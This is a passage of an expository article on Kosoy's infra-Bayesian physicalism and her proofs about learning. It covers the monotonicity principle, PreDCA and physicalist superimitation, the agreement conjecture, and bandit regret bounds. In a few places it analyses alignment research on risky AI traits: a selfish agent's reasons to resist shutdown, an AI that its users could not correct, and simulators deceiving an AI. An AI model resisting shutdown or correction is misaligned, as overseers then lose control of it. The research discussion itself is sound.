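therefore changes none of the agent's evaluations, and $L'$ never rises when more computations run. This is the monotonicity principle: an IBP agent cannot place negative value on a computation being run.

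The principle leaves some freedom in what an agent prefers. Kosoy gives the example of an agent that cares only about the experiences of being in a red room and a green room. Having neither experience must be worst or tied for worst, and having both must be best or tied for best, but the agent may prefer red to green or green to red. For a selfish agent, death is always the worst outcome, which gives it a strong reason to resist being shut down, and extra copies of itself can never make things worse. The loss function that Kosoy and Appel constructed for selfish agents counts only the best-off copy, so any number of miserable copies would make no difference as long as one was happy.

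Kosoy called the principle a "bizarre constraint" in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* because people can easily imagine worlds that are worse than nothing. She had only speculative explanations for it. In 2021, she and Appel had thought the most plausible one was that perfect physicalists must obey the principle but humans aren't perfect physicalists. They also considered that the formalism might be wrong, that an agent can never be sure death is the end, and that people should simply accept the principle.

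They argued that an AI with this constraint might still do little harm. It would choose wrongly between the destruction of everything and something even worse, but a great deal would already have gone wrong before it faced that choice. It might also create several disconnected worlds and ignore how bad some of them were. It would usually have no reason to do this, but an AI seeking a compromise between Alice and Bob could give each a separate world, and Alice's might contain things that Bob would consider atrocities.

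Ruling out hidden computations would have avoided the monotonicity principle, but Kosoy and Appel had a reason to allow them. A more detailed description of the world may reveal small features that depend on a program, such as a second register that copies its output. If the coarser description had already ruled out that the program was running, the finer one would contradict it. They wanted more detail only to narrow down what the agent considers possible. *Infra-Bayesianism naturally leads to the monotonicity principle* attributes the principle to worst-case reasoning itself. An ordinary Bayesian has no reason to think that the universe secretly contains more torture than ice cream, so it still tries to prevent the torture it can see. An infra-Bayesian agent assumes the worst about what it can't see, that the quarks are full of torture and contain no ice cream, so it has no reason to prevent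 the visible torture.

### Kosoy's repair

In a short post after the 2023 restatement, Kosoy proposed a way to remove the principle. Ogren, who is married to her, later wrote it up with definitions and proofs and credits her with all the mathematics. In the new version, a hypothesis is a belief directly about the computational universe $y$ and the set $\alpha$. The main condition is that if a hypothesis allows some $\alpha$, it must also allow each member of $\alpha$ to be the true computational universe. An agent therefore can't know that $7\times9=63$ unless something in the universe computes it. Kosoy's informal reading is that if one program's output determines whether another will run, the first must run, and that logically equivalent programs run together or not at all.

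Kosoy introduced a conservative bridge transform to get such hypotheses from physics. It starts from the beliefs that the original transform allows and keeps only the maximal ones, in which no set $\alpha$ could be larger. It then adds back what the new condition requires. Her intuition is that a program doesn't run unless the hypothesis contains a reason why it must. For the constant register, only $\alpha=\{0,1\}$ remains, so the program isn't running. An agent that wants it not to run now has a worst-case loss of 0 with the constant register and 1 with the copying one, so it will switch the simulation off.

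Ogren proves that this transform can produce every hypothesis that meets the new condition, including ones on which certain programs are not running. But unlike with the original transform, narrowing the agent's belief can lead to a conclusion that the broader belief had ruled out. Suppose there is only one possible physical state. If the agent knows nothing about the program's output, the conservative transform implies that the program isn't running. If the agent then narrows its belief to "the output is 1", the transform implies that the program is running.

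Kosoy and Appel considered a very similar fix in 2021 but rejected it because they expected it to damage the agent's ability to learn. Kosoy still thinks that the old principle reflects something true about learning, namely that an agent can learn that a program is running but can't become confident that one is not. The repair removes the restriction on values, but nobody has yet shown how well an agent with the new hypotheses can learn. Ogren calls the missing connection to learning theory the biggest remaining hole in IBP.

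### Quantum mechanics as a test

Kosoy and Appel's original article dealt with classical states and listed quantum physics as an open problem. In *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2024), Gergely Szucs worked out a toy quantum version, building on a question and several ideas from Kosoy. An agent with a memory tape measures and acts on a quantum system, and the two evolve together under the ordinary quantum laws, without collapse when the agent makes a measurement. The agent assigns no probabilities to its own policy. For each policy, the Born rule gives the probabilities of measurement results for each measurable quantity separately, but the model leaves the correlations between different quantities unspecified. Szucs then applies the original bridge transform to find which histories the universe runs the agent on.

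Szucs compares the result with the Copenhagen interpretation, in which each observation collapses the quantum state to a single outcome. He shows that the two can differ on the probability that a given history doesn't happen, using an example with only one qubit and two possible actions. In the same example, the universe can run the agent on two incompatible histories at once, so he describes the picture as a form of the many-worlds interpretation.

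Weaker forms of agreement do hold. Szucs proved upper and lower bounds on the highest probability that no copy of the agent experiences an event, in terms of the event's Copenhagen probability. This highest probability is close to 1 if the event is very unlikely by the Born rule and close to 0 if it is very likely. He has to use the probability that no copy experiences the event because, under the original transform, monotonicity makes the highest probability that some copy experiences a given history always equal to 1.

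He also proved that over a long horizon the lowest achievable average loss is the same in both interpretations if the agent can always get from any state to any other. The average loss of a particular policy can still differ between them. For example, if the first measurement determines everything that follows, IBP gives more weight to the branches with low losses. This optimistic weighting fits a loss function that counts the best-off copy.

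Szucs also applies the framework to Wigner's friend. The friend measures a particle in a sealed laboratory, and then Wigner measures the whole laboratory, including the friend. If there is no collapse, Wigner's result can be certain, even though a friend who believes in collapse would expect it to be random. Szucs gives the friend a loss that depends only on what Wigner sees. An IBP friend then chooses the policy that is best without collapse, which differs from the one a believer in collapse chooses.

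The article tests whether IBP can accommodate quantum theory, and IBP mostly passes. Szucs assumes the Born rule from the start, so the article doesn't test IBP against experiments. The toy model also divides the universe into an agent and an environment by hand, a division that IBP should make unnecessary.

### From PreDCA to physicalist superimitation

If one can tell from a hypothesis which programs the universe runs, and from a program whether it is an agent and what it wants, one can instruct an AI to find its users in its own model of the world and serve their goals. Kosoy first proposed this in 2022 as PreDCA (precursor detection, classification and assistance). A precursor is an agent that could have prevented the AI from existing by acting differently. The AI would find and classify its precursors under every hypothesis. It would discard any hypothesis with a malign precursor, because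 a simulation run by something like Mu should have one. It would then combine the utility functions of its human precursors.

The classifier was a weak point because Kosoy had no concrete plan for building one and expected to need results from neuroscience. In follow-up notes she proposed to identify the user by how closely the user and the AI influence each other, and came to think the AI might not need to filter out malign hypotheses. By 2023 these changes had become the core of the proposal. She renamed it physicalist superimitation, after the idea of an AI that takes another agent's policy and pursues that agent's goals much better than the agent does. The proposal is one possible application of the agenda, not its main justification. The AI would follow four steps for each hypothesis in its prior.

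**Detecting agents.** The bridge transform gives the programs that are running, and a measure of agency picks out the agents among them. The 2021 article already defined the intelligence of a program relative to a loss function as

$$g=-\log\Pr_{\pi\sim\xi}\big[L(\pi)\le L(\pi_G)\big],$$

where $\pi_G$ is the program's actual policy, $L(\pi)$ is the expected loss of a policy, and $\pi$ is a random policy from a distribution $\xi$ that favours simple ones. With logarithms to base 2, a program has $g=10$ if about one random policy in a thousand does as well.

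Any object would otherwise score highly on the goal of behaving exactly as it does, so PreDCA subtracted the number of bits needed to describe the goal. Suppose a random policy has a $2^{-400}$ chance of playing chess as well as some program does, and "win at chess" takes 50 bits to describe. The program's score for this goal is $400 - 50 = 350$. Now consider the goal of behaving exactly as the program does. If the program's policy takes 1,000 bits to describe, a random policy has about a $2^{-1000}$ chance of matching it, but the goal also takes about 1,000 bits to describe, so the score is close to 0.

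The 2023 version, the algorithmic descriptive agency measure (ADAM), is based on the same trade-off. Kosoy describes it as roughly the number of bits in a policy's description that contribute to its agency. So far it is defined only for agents that, like AIXI, are separate from their environment, and it has AIXI's other problems too.

**Identifying the user.** Kosoy imagines that the AI starts running in a room with one person, who reads everything it prints on a screen while it watches them through a camera. Each quickly affects what the other sees, and early in the AI's history no other agent is so closely connected to it. In the notes on PreDCA, she measured this connection by how much information a random action by one agent would carry about the other's observations. The AI discards any hypothesis under which it finds no user or more than one. It also considers only the user as they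 were before it began to influence them, so it gains nothing by changing what they want. The designers would have to set the threshold for agency correctly and keep other agents out of the room.

**Inferring the user's utility function.** Because the AI identifies the user as a program, it can access what they would do in any situation, not only what it has watched them do. It looks for the goal that best explains this behaviour without being contrived. Kosoy conjectured that a perfect agent's behaviour nearly determines its utility function. She later noted that the conjecture is false as stated, though other versions might be true. Another difficulty is that the AI can infer goals exactly only for a perfect agent, whose planning it can't improve on. With an imperfect agent, errors in the inferred goals might cancel out the gains from better planning. To address this, Kosoy suggests modelling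 the user and the AI as metacognitive agents, which can run programs and learn from the results, and giving the AI the faster computer.

The AI chooses the policy with the highest expected utility. For each hypothesis, it uses the utility function of the user it found under that hypothesis. In a more elaborate version, the possible users then bargain for an improvement on this policy. These steps specify what the AI should optimise, but Kosoy has no practical algorithm for optimising it and leaves finding one for much later in the agenda.

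This kind of AI is not corrigible in the usual sense. It defers to people only as far as the utility function it infers for them requires, so if it became confident in a wrong inference, they might be unable to correct it. Kosoy listed this among PreDCA's weaknesses, but she is also pessimistic about building on corrigibility, which she doesn't consider a natural concept.

### The Physicalist Agreement Conjecture

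Kosoy's criterion for alignment is that the AI should approximately maximise the user's expected utility according to the user's own beliefs. The AI can still use its better knowledge, because it can start from the user's beliefs and update them on much more evidence. The criterion therefore requires the AI to share the user's starting beliefs as well as their values. An AI that started with very different beliefs might come to accept a hypothesis the user would never have endorsed, such as Mu's simulation.

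PSI is supposed to prevent this through the Physicalist Agreement Conjecture, according to which two IBP agents will end up with similar beliefs if they live in the same universe, start with similar priors and share most of their evidence. The conjecture is informal. IBP has no general update rule, so one would have to define "similar beliefs" through what the agents do.

The argument for it compares two agents, Alice and Bob. If they are like AIXI and Alice is much more influential, she has good reason to suspect that someone is simulating her point of view to manipulate her, while Bob has much less reason to suspect this about himself. They can therefore reach very different conclusions from the same events. Now suppose they are IBP agents. Anyone who simulates Alice's point of view also has to simulate Bob, because she observes him closely. Bob identifies himself with his program wherever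 it runs, so he expects to find himself in Alice's simulation too. The two should therefore find it about equally plausible that they are in a simulation. If Alice is the AI and Bob is the user, the AI would take the possibility of a simulation seriously only if the user should too. The simulation would also contain the user, and the AI would still be serving the user's goals.

This could fail if a crude simulation of the user were enough to deceive the AI. Kosoy replied that the simulation would have to be good enough that the AI couldn't tell the difference, and that one could let the agent detector accept rough copies. A reader suggested that simulators might make themselves more closely connected to the AI than the user is. Kosoy answered that they would still have to reproduce everything the AI can see, including its exchanges with the user, so they can't weaken the user's connection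 to the AI. This doesn't rule out a simulator that is more closely connected to the AI than the user is.

In her 2022 notes, Kosoy raised a deeper worry that the agents might converge only if they also have similar utility functions. The AI gets its utility function from the user it finds in its hypotheses, so the argument would then assume part of its conclusion. She thought this circularity might be resolvable but didn't say how.

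The conjecture also covers only IBP agents, and it is unclear whether people are IBP agents. In 2023, before the repair, Kosoy saw three options. The first was to treat people as physicalists and either explain away their apparent violations of monotonicity or change the framework. The second was to treat them as agents with a privileged point of view and build an AI that gives this privilege to the user instead of itself, for which she had only an early sketch. The third was to translate their values into a form that an IBP agent can use, which at the time meant ignoring any computation they would rather not have run. The repair makes the first option much easier, because a physicalist can now consider some worlds worse than nothing, but it doesn't supply the agreement theorem. In a later review, Kosoy said the monotonicity problem had been by far the biggest issue with the framework and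 therefore with PSI.

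## Proofs that infra-Bayesian agents can learn, 2024 to 2025

The 2020 sequences left open which collections of laws an agent can learn and how many rounds the learning would take. Kosoy and Appel partly answered these questions in three peer-reviewed papers written for academic learning theorists. Kosoy posted *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024), based on her master's thesis, in May 2024, and the final version appeared in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in July 2025. The Conference on Learning Theory (COLT) published *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* by Appel and Kosoy (2025). Kosoy and Pathak (2026) list the third paper, Kosoy's *Ambiguous Online Learning*, under COLT 2026 in their follow-up, *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*.

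These proofs are the agenda's strongest evidence. They show what follows from their assumptions, but not whether a real agent's world meets those assumptions.

### Regret against a guarantee

Two of the papers study versions of the multi-armed bandit problem. In each of $T$ rounds, the agent pulls one of several arms and sees an outcome, which determines its reward. In the ordinary stochastic version, each arm has a fixed but unknown distribution of outcomes. In the infra-Bayesian version, each arm has a credal set, and Murphy can pick a different distribution from it in every round based on the agent's past behaviour.

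Suppose a steady arm pays 1 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6, and an erratic arm pays 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.9. Both otherwise pay nothing. Someone who knew these intervals, but not what Murphy would pick, could guarantee an average of 0.4 per round by always pulling the steady arm. Infra-Bayesian regret is the agent's shortfall from the best such guarantee. If the model $M$ assigns the credal set $M(a)$ to arm $a$, the arm's guaranteed reward is

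$$f^M(a)=\min_{\mu\in M(a)}\mathbb{E}_\mu[r],$$

and the regret over $T$ rounds is

$$T\max_a f^M(a)-\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\Big].$$

A regret bound limits this quantity for every way Murphy could behave that is consistent with $M$.

The benchmark stays at 0.4 even if the erratic arm happens to yield 0.9 throughout. An agent that never leaves the steady arm then has no regret, although by the usual standard it may be losing 0.5 in every round. This standard is stricter than it seems because the agent has to meet the benchmark of every true model in its hypothesis class, and several can be true at once. If the class also contains a model in which the erratic arm yields at least 0.85, that model is true here and the benchmark rises to 0.85. Appel and Kosoy use this to argue that a low-regret agent will exploit a world that isn't hostile. How well it does so depends on whether some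 hypothesis describes the opportunity.

An agent with only one model has nothing to learn, so suppose it also considers a rival model in which the erratic arm pays at least 0.5. A simple optimistic strategy is to pull the erratic arm until its record contradicts the rival model. If Murphy pays 0.3 from the start, a hundred pulls are enough to make an average of 0.5 very implausible, and by then the agent has lost about 10 relative to the benchmark of 0.4. Murphy can delay this discovery only by giving the agent more reward. If Murphy pays 0.9 for a thousand rounds and 0.3 after that, the running average takes another 2,000 rounds to fall to 0.5. By that time the agent has collected about 1,500, well above the 1,200 that the steady arm guaranteed.

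The two-arm problem doesn't require a new theory, because existing algorithms for adversarial bandits compete with the best single arm in hindsight, which always earns at least the guaranteed amount. Kosoy and Pathak note that one of these algorithms, Exp3, therefore solves the infra-Bayesian problem for any finite number of arms, with regret of order $\sqrt{T}$ up to logarithmic factors. But its regret also grows with the square root of the number of arms, which makes it useless when there are astronomically many. In reinforcement learning, where an arm might be a whole policy, competing with the best choice in hindsight can even require regret exponential in the length of an episode. Measuring regret against the guaranteed amount instead avoids this result.

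### Bandits with linear constraints

Kosoy's thesis covers large sets of arms by assuming that a single unknown vector $z$ determines the credal set of every arm. What the agent learns about one arm then tells it something about the others. The credal set of arm $a$ contains every distribution $\mu$ that satisfies

$$F(a,z,\mu)=0,$$

where $F$ is a known function, linear in $z$ and linear in $\mu$.

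For example, let each arm be a game the agent can win, draw or lose, with rewards of 1, ½ and 0. For each game, the vector $z$ might determine that losses are $k$ times as likely as draws, but not the chance of winning. In the worst case the agent never wins, so its guaranteed expected reward is $\frac{1}{2(1+k)}$, which is 0.25 for $k=1$ and 0.1 for $k=4$. The agent learns about $k$ from draws and losses. If Murphy lets it win every time, it learns nothing about $k$, but it has no regret.

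Kosoy's algorithm, IUCB, uses optimism, like the agent with the two arms. It picks the most promising hypothesis it hasn't ruled out and plays the best arm under that hypothesis until the average outcome strays too far from what the hypothesis allows. It then narrows its set of hypotheses and starts again.

The bound depends on how many dimensions the agent has to learn and on two quantities that ordinary linear bandits don't need. One, $R$, generalises the condition number of a matrix, which measures how much small errors in the data can distort a solution. The other, which Appel and Kosoy call the sine, measures the angle at which the constraints meet the boundary of the set of possible distributions. If they meet at a shallow angle, a point can satisfy the constraints, lie just outside the boundary, and still be far from any distribution the hypothesis allows. With a sine of 0.1, it can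 be ten times as far from the credal set as from the boundary. Writing $\sigma$ for the sine, $Z$ for the dimension of the space containing $z$, and $W$ for the dimension of the values of $F$, Appel and Kosoy give the thesis bound as

$$\tilde O\Big(Z^2\big(\tfrac1\sigma+1\big)R\sqrt{WT}\Big),$$

where the tilde hides logarithmic factors. Neither the number of arms nor the number of outcomes appears.

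The agent needs four times as many rounds to halve its average regret per round, compared with 16 times as many under the adviser theorems of 2017. No algorithm can improve on order $\sqrt T$ in general, because ordinary linear bandits are a special case with a lower bound of that order. Kosoy also proves a regret bound of order $\ln T$ for problems with a fixed gap between the best value and the alternatives, along with lower bounds for particular cases. She does not address how much computation the algorithm needs.

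### Which classes can an agent learn?

Appel and Kosoy drop the linear constraints and ask what makes any class of models learnable. They build on the decision-estimation coefficient (DEC), a quantity from ordinary learning theory that Foster, Kakade and colleagues introduced in *The Statistical Complexity of Interactive Decision Making* (2021). The idea is that a good action should either earn nearly as much as the best one or help to distinguish between models. The DEC measures how much regret a learner might suffer in a round in which it learns little.

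To define it, one needs a measure of how easily data can distinguish two distributions. The DEC uses the Hellinger distance $D_H$, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never produce the same outcome. For finitely many outcomes,

$$D_H^2(\mu,\nu)=\tfrac12\sum_o\big(\sqrt{\mu(o)}-\sqrt{\nu(o)}\big)^2.$$

Let $\hat M$ be the learner's current estimate of the world and $\mathcal H$ its class of models. In one standard version of the DEC, the learner chooses a probability distribution $p$ over actions, and an opponent then chooses the model that makes $p$ look worst, but only from models that $p$ would barely distinguish from the estimate:

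$$\min_p\max_{M\in\mathcal H}\Big\{\max_a f^M(a)-\mathbb{E}_{a\sim p}[f^M(a)]\ \Big|\ \mathbb{E}_{a\sim p}\big[D_H^2(\hat M(a),M(a))\big]\le\varepsilon^2\Big\}.$$

Appel and Kosoy make three changes. They first replace the distance, because a model that allows everything the estimate predicts, and more besides, is not in conflict with it. They define the distance from a credal set $\Psi$ to a credal set $\Phi$ as

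$$D_H(\Psi\to\Phi)=\max_{\mu\in\Psi}\min_{\nu\in\Phi}D_H(\mu,\nu),$$

which is zero whenever $\Psi$ lies inside $\Phi$. The distance from the steady arm's interval to the erratic arm's is therefore 0, while in the opposite direction it is about 0.26. They also compare the guaranteed value of $M$ with the reward the estimate predicts, $f^{\hat M}(a)$, since the worst case under $M$ may not be what is happening.

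Finally, they soften the cutoff. With a strict one, they could prove nothing about models just beyond it. In the softened version, the opponent spreads a total weight of at most 1 over the models, and a model at twice the allowed squared distance can still count with weight one half. If $w$ denotes these weights, the "fuzzy" DEC is

$$\mathrm{dec}_\varepsilon(\mathcal H,\hat M)=\min_p\max_w\Big\{\mathbb{E}_{w,p}\big[\max_{a'} f^M(a')-f^{\hat M}(a)\big]\ \Big|\ \mathbb{E}_{w,p}\big[D_H^2(\hat M(a)\to M(a))\big]\le\varepsilon^2\Big\},$$

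where the averages run over models $M$, with weights $w$, and actions $a$ drawn from $p$.

For the two arms, suppose the estimate is that the steady arm yields 0.4 and the erratic arm 0.3. The agent considers the original model and the rival in which the erratic arm yields at least 0.5. If it always pulls the steady arm, it never tests the rival and could be missing 0.1 per round. If it pulls the erratic arm with probability $p$, it expects to give up $0.1p$, but the opponent can then place a weight of only about $47\varepsilon^2/p$ on the rival. The best compromise is $p\approx6.9\varepsilon$, which gives a fuzzy DEC of about $1.4\varepsilon$ for this estimate. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, the agent should pull the erratic arm about 7 per cent of the time.

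The algorithm, Estimations to Decisions (E2D), repeats this calculation in every round. It obtains an estimate, finds the best compromise $p$, draws an action from it, and discards models that have strayed too far from its past estimates. Its regret is at most

$$2T\,\mathrm{dec}_\varepsilon(\mathcal H)+\alpha+2T\delta,\qquad \varepsilon=\sqrt{\beta/T}.$$

Here $\mathrm{dec}_\varepsilon(\mathcal H)$ is the coefficient for the worst possible estimate, $\beta$ bounds the total squared distance from the estimates to a true model, $\alpha$ bounds how much the estimates overstate the reward, and $\delta$ is the probability that either bound fails. If the coefficient shrinks in proportion to $\varepsilon$ and $\beta$ grows logarithmically, the first term is of order $\sqrt T$ up to logarithmic factors.

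Appel and Kosoy also prove a lower bound. For three rates at which the coefficient might shrink, and ignoring the difficulty of estimation, the bounds depend on the number of rounds as follows:

| Coefficient shrinks like | Upper bound on regret | Lower bound on regret |
|---|---|---|
| $\varepsilon$ | $T^{1/2}$ | Theorem doesn't apply |
| $\varepsilon^{1/2}$ | $T^{3/4}$ | $T^{1/2}$ |
| $\varepsilon^{1/3}$ | $T^{5/6}$ | $T^{3/4}$ |

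The two bounds don't meet, so they often don't determine the true rate. The corresponding lower bound for ordinary models is much tighter. Still, the two bounds answer the question that the sequences left, at least for regret that grows like $T$ to some power below 1. No algorithm achieves such regret if the coefficient shrinks more slowly than every power of $\varepsilon$. E2D achieves it if the coefficient shrinks at least as fast as some power of $\varepsilon$ and the agent can keep its estimation errors small enough.

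### Estimating with a prediction market

E2D needs good estimates, which Bayes' rule can't supply because an incomplete model doesn't assign probabilities to everything. Appel and Kosoy instead use an imaginary prediction market, the Robust Universal Estimator. They cite Garrabrant induction (also called logical induction) as an inspiration. It assigns probabilities to mathematical statements by setting prices in a market that no efficiently computable trader can exploit. Kosoy's 2017 forecasting theorem already used a similar market, but it guaranteed convergence without the explicit error bounds E2D needs.

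The estimator works as follows.

1. Each model in the class gets a bettor with an equal share of half the initial wealth. Nearly all of the other half goes to a pessimist, who bets that rewards will be lower than the market predicts. A last bettor, with a negligible stake, only prevents divisions by zero.
2. For each action, the estimator sets the market's odds on the outcomes so that the bettors' total wealth will stay the same whatever happens. These odds are the estimate.
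3. Each model's bettor finds the distribution in its credal set that is closest to the market's odds, and bets on the difference.
4. After the outcome, the bettors who were right gain wealth from those who were wrong, and so have more influence on the next odds.

As in the 2017 proof, no bettor can win without limit, so the odds can't keep violating a true model. If the class contains $|\mathcal H|$ models, the total squared error relative to any true model is at most $\ln(2|\mathcal H|/\delta)$ with probability $1-\delta$. For 1,000 models and $\delta=0.01$, that is about 12, however many rounds the agent plays. This is close to the bound for Bayesian updating when one of its hypotheses is exactly right.

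This also works for the paired digits, where Bayes' rule failed. A bettor whose model is only that the second digit copies the first doesn't need to guess the first. It can adopt the market's odds on the first digit and bet only on the second.

The pessimist is necessary because an estimate can be consistent with a true model and still be too high. Suppose a true model puts an arm's payoff at 0.7 or more, and the arm always pays 0.8. An estimate of 0.9 is consistent with the model, so the model's bettor has no reason to bet against it, but the agent will keep expecting more than it gets. The pessimist profits from this error, which limits the total error to the order of $\sqrt T$.

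For infinite classes, Appel and Kosoy choose finitely many models so that every other model is close to one of them. They then enlarge each chosen model's credal sets to include everything nearby and run the market on the enlarged models. An ordinary model can't be enlarged this way because it must specify a single distribution. For a finite-dimensional class, the estimation error grows only as $\ln T$.

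### From bandits to episodes

The general theorem improves on Kosoy's thesis. For bandits with linear constraints and finitely many arms and outcomes, it reduces the dependence on the dimension from $Z^2$ to $Z$, the same as for ordinary linear bandits.

The framework also covers reinforcement learning in episodes. The agent chooses a policy for a whole episode, so the policy plays the part of an arm, and the sequence of states and rewards is the outcome. In principle, a model could assign a credal set directly to each policy, as a law does, and so describe a predictor that reads the policy. The bound that Appel and Kosoy prove for reinforcement learning concerns something more familiar, the robust Markov decision process, in which each state and action leads to a credal set of next states and rewards. With $S$ states, $A$ actions, $H$ steps per episode and $T$ episodes, the regret is at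 most

$$\tilde O\big(H\sqrt{S^3AT}\big).$$

This requires the total reward to be normalised so that, for some way Murphy could behave, the agent's expected reward from the remaining steps never exceeds 1. The best earlier bound grew like $T^{2/3}$.

In their proof, Appel and Kosoy construct a weaker model for every robust MDP in the class, one that leaves most actions unconstrained. For each state and step, it specifies one action and a lower bound on the expected value of that action's reward plus a score for the next state. The weaker model is true whenever the original is, and an agent with low regret on one has low regret on the other. The agent therefore needs to learn only one action and its bound per state and step, rather than what every action does.

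The square root is a better rate, but it is multiplied by large factors. With 10 states, 4 actions and 10 steps per episode, and leaving out constant and logarithmic factors, the bound drops below the trivial limit of 1 per episode only after 400,000 episodes. If one removes the factor of $H$ that comes from the earlier result's different reward scale, the new bound becomes smaller than the earlier one only after about 40 million episodes.

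### Predicting sets of labels

Kosoy's third paper, *Ambiguous Online Learning* (2025), leaves out actions, rewards and probabilities, and studies learning with hypotheses that specify only which outcomes are possible. She came to the subject while looking for a language in which an agent could build complex hypotheses from simple parts.

In each round the learner sees an instance $x$, predicts a set $\alpha$ of labels, and then sees one label $y$. A hypothesis $h$ assigns to each instance the set of labels it allows. If $h^*$ is the true hypothesis, the prediction is correct when

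$$y\in\alpha\subseteq h^*(x).$$

Suppose the learner predicts the next symbol in a Python program, and the text so far ends in "2==". A digit or a variable name can follow, but a "#" can't. If the learner allows only digits and a variable name follows, it has been overconfident. If it also allows "#", it has been underconfident. The learner sees its overconfident mistakes at once, but it gets no feedback on the underconfident ones, because the observed symbol doesn't reveal which others were possible.

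In ordinary online learning, where each hypothesis gives a single label, the number of mistakes an adversary can force is the Littlestone dimension of the hypothesis class. The worst-case number of mistakes over $T$ rounds is then either constant or proportional to $T$. Kosoy proves that learning with sets of labels adds exactly one possibility, so that the smallest mistake bound a learner can guarantee is constant, of order $\sqrt T$, or of order $T$, up to logarithmic factors.

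A simple hypothesis class shows where the square root comes from. The instances are the natural numbers and the labels are 0 and 1. Each hypothesis $h_k$ allows only the label 1 at the instance $k$ and both labels everywhere else. The learner doesn't know $k$. If it always predicts both labels, it is wrong every time $k$ comes up. If it predicts only 1 on new instances, the adversary can make it wrong in every round by showing it a new instance with the label 0.

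The learner can compromise by predicting both labels at an instance until it has seen at least $\sqrt T$ 1s and no 0 there, then predicting only 1 until a 0 appears. It makes at most $\sqrt T$ underconfident mistakes at $k$. At any other instance it can be overconfident at most once, because a single 0 proves that both labels are possible. Each overconfident mistake requires $\sqrt T$ earlier rounds at that instance, so there are at most $\sqrt T$ of them. The total is at most $2\sqrt T$, or 200 mistakes in 10,000 rounds. Kosoy's lower bound shows that no deterministic learner can guarantee fewer than 100.

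To decide which case a class belongs to, Kosoy defines an "ambiguous Littlestone dimension" using trees that describe an adversary's strategy. At each branching point, the adversary presents an instance and has several labels it might reveal. If the learner's prediction leaves one out, the adversary reveals that label, making the prediction overconfident. If the prediction includes them all, the adversary reveals a label reserved for this case and continues towards a hypothesis that forbids one of the others, making the prediction underconfident. The dimension is the largest number of mistakes that such a tree can force. Kosoy proves that it equals the smallest mistake bound a deterministic learner can guarantee. When the dimension is finite, the number of mistakes is constant.

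If it is infinite, the number is at least about $\sqrt T$. It stays near that level as long as the ordinary Littlestone dimension $L$ is finite, where $L$ treats each set of labels as a single label. The upper bound is

$$C\,P\sqrt{L\,T\log(|\Lambda|\,T)}.$$

Here $C$ is a constant, and $\Lambda$ is the collection of sets that the hypotheses use, together with their intersections and the set of all labels. $P$ is the number of labels needed to determine any set in $\Lambda$. If the sets are boxes in a grid, two opposite corners determine a box in any number of dimensions, so $P=2$. When $L$ is infinite, an adversary can force a mistake in every round.

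A learner can be forced to make many more mistakes when hypotheses leave some labels open. With 1,000 ordinary hypotheses, it can make at most 9 mistakes by halving the number of candidates with each one. With 1,000 hypotheses of the form $h_k$, an adversary with a million rounds can force 999 mistakes. Kosoy's algorithm for shorter games gives each surviving hypothesis a weight and predicts every label allowed by hypotheses with enough total weight. Unusually, a hypothesis gains weight each time the learner predicts a label that the hypothesis forbids. The learner can't see its underconfident mistakes, so it gives more weight to hypotheses under which it has already made many.

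Learning theorists had already found the same three cases in a problem called apple tasting, in which a learner sorts apples into good and bad but finds out whether it was right only when it tastes one. Kosoy proves that every apple-tasting problem translates into a problem about sets of labels with the same number of mistakes, which explains the match. The paper assumes that one of the hypotheses is true, although that hypothesis may leave a great deal open. Kosoy reports that her first attempts to remove this assumption suggest that the classical methods don't carry over.

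### Computation

The bounds are stated in terms of rounds or mistakes, so an agent that meets them might still need far too much computation. E2D has to solve an optimisation problem over all models and all policies in every round. Appel and Kosoy leave open whether a polynomial-time algorithm can achieve regret of order $\sqrt T$ for episodic robust MDPs.

In October 2026, Kosoy and Pathak found a class of bandits with linear constraints for which such an algorithm exists. They assume that the arms and the outcomes each form a ball. The constraints then define a flat subspace of possible (arm, average outcome) pairs. The agent approximates this subspace from within, starting with a tiny ellipsoid and stretching it when an arm's average outcome falls outside. Because the ellipsoid is smaller than the subspace, the agent underestimates what Murphy can do, which makes it optimistic. Each stretch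 enlarges the ellipsoid substantially, so the number of stretches grows only like $\ln T$.

In a first version, the agent plays each arm for a fixed block of $n$ rounds. Each block that doesn't stretch the ellipsoid adds about $\sqrt n$ to the regret, and the few that do add at most about $n$. The total regret is of order $n+T/\sqrt n$, which is smallest at $n=T^{2/3}$, where it is of order $T^{2/3}$. If the agent instead ends a block as soon as the evidence against its current ellipsoid is strong enough, the regret falls to $\sqrt T$. Kosoy and Pathak credit this improvement to an OpenAI model, GPT 6 Astra, which worked from their notes.

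Kosoy and Pathak also show that the problem becomes NP-hard if the outcomes form a simplex, which is the natural shape when a hypothesis constrains the probabilities of finitely many outcomes. The same happens if the arms form a general polytope, or if the constraints depend on the arm, the outcome and the hypothesis through a product of all three. In these cases, finding the best arm is hard even when the true hypothesis is known. They also construct another class in which planning is easy but learning is still hard, so a fast way to find the best arm wouldn't always be enough. The hope in the 2018 outline was to settle what is learnable in principle and then reach efficient algorithms. These results suggest that the later stages will need much more restricted hypotheses than the first.

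Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) implemented an infra-Bayesian agent for small problems in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*. The agent stores an infradistribution as a finite list of a-measures and applies the infra-Bayesian update to each. In a test where the agents couldn't assign probabilities to everything, it had lower worst-case regret than conventional agents, and it took only the closed box in Newcomb's problem. A workshop at the 2026 Reinforcement Learning Conference accepted the paper. The results are experimental and cover only problems in which the agent's actions don't change the state of the world.

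### Traps and larger worlds

In the two bandit papers, each action has the same credal set in every round, whatever the agent did before. The agent therefore loses at most the reward of one round, or of one episode, by making a mistake. An agent at the two-button panel could press the wrong button and lose that episode, but the panel would then reset for the next one. In her work on advisers, Kosoy had criticised regret bounds that rely on such resets.

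The reinforcement learning bound also assumes that the agent can list every state. A world with only 20 independent yes-or-no features has about a million states, and the factor $S^3$ then makes the bound uninformative for the first $10^{18}$ episodes. Richer classes would need hypotheses that exploit their structure, as the linear constraints do for bandits.

The adviser theorems of 2017 and 2019 handle traps without resets, but they assume that one of the agent's hypotheses describes the environment completely. The newer papers remove that assumption but have no adviser, so neither set of theorems covers an agent that could make an irreversible mistake and whose hypotheses describe the environment only partly.

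## The 2023 restatement and how the priorities changed

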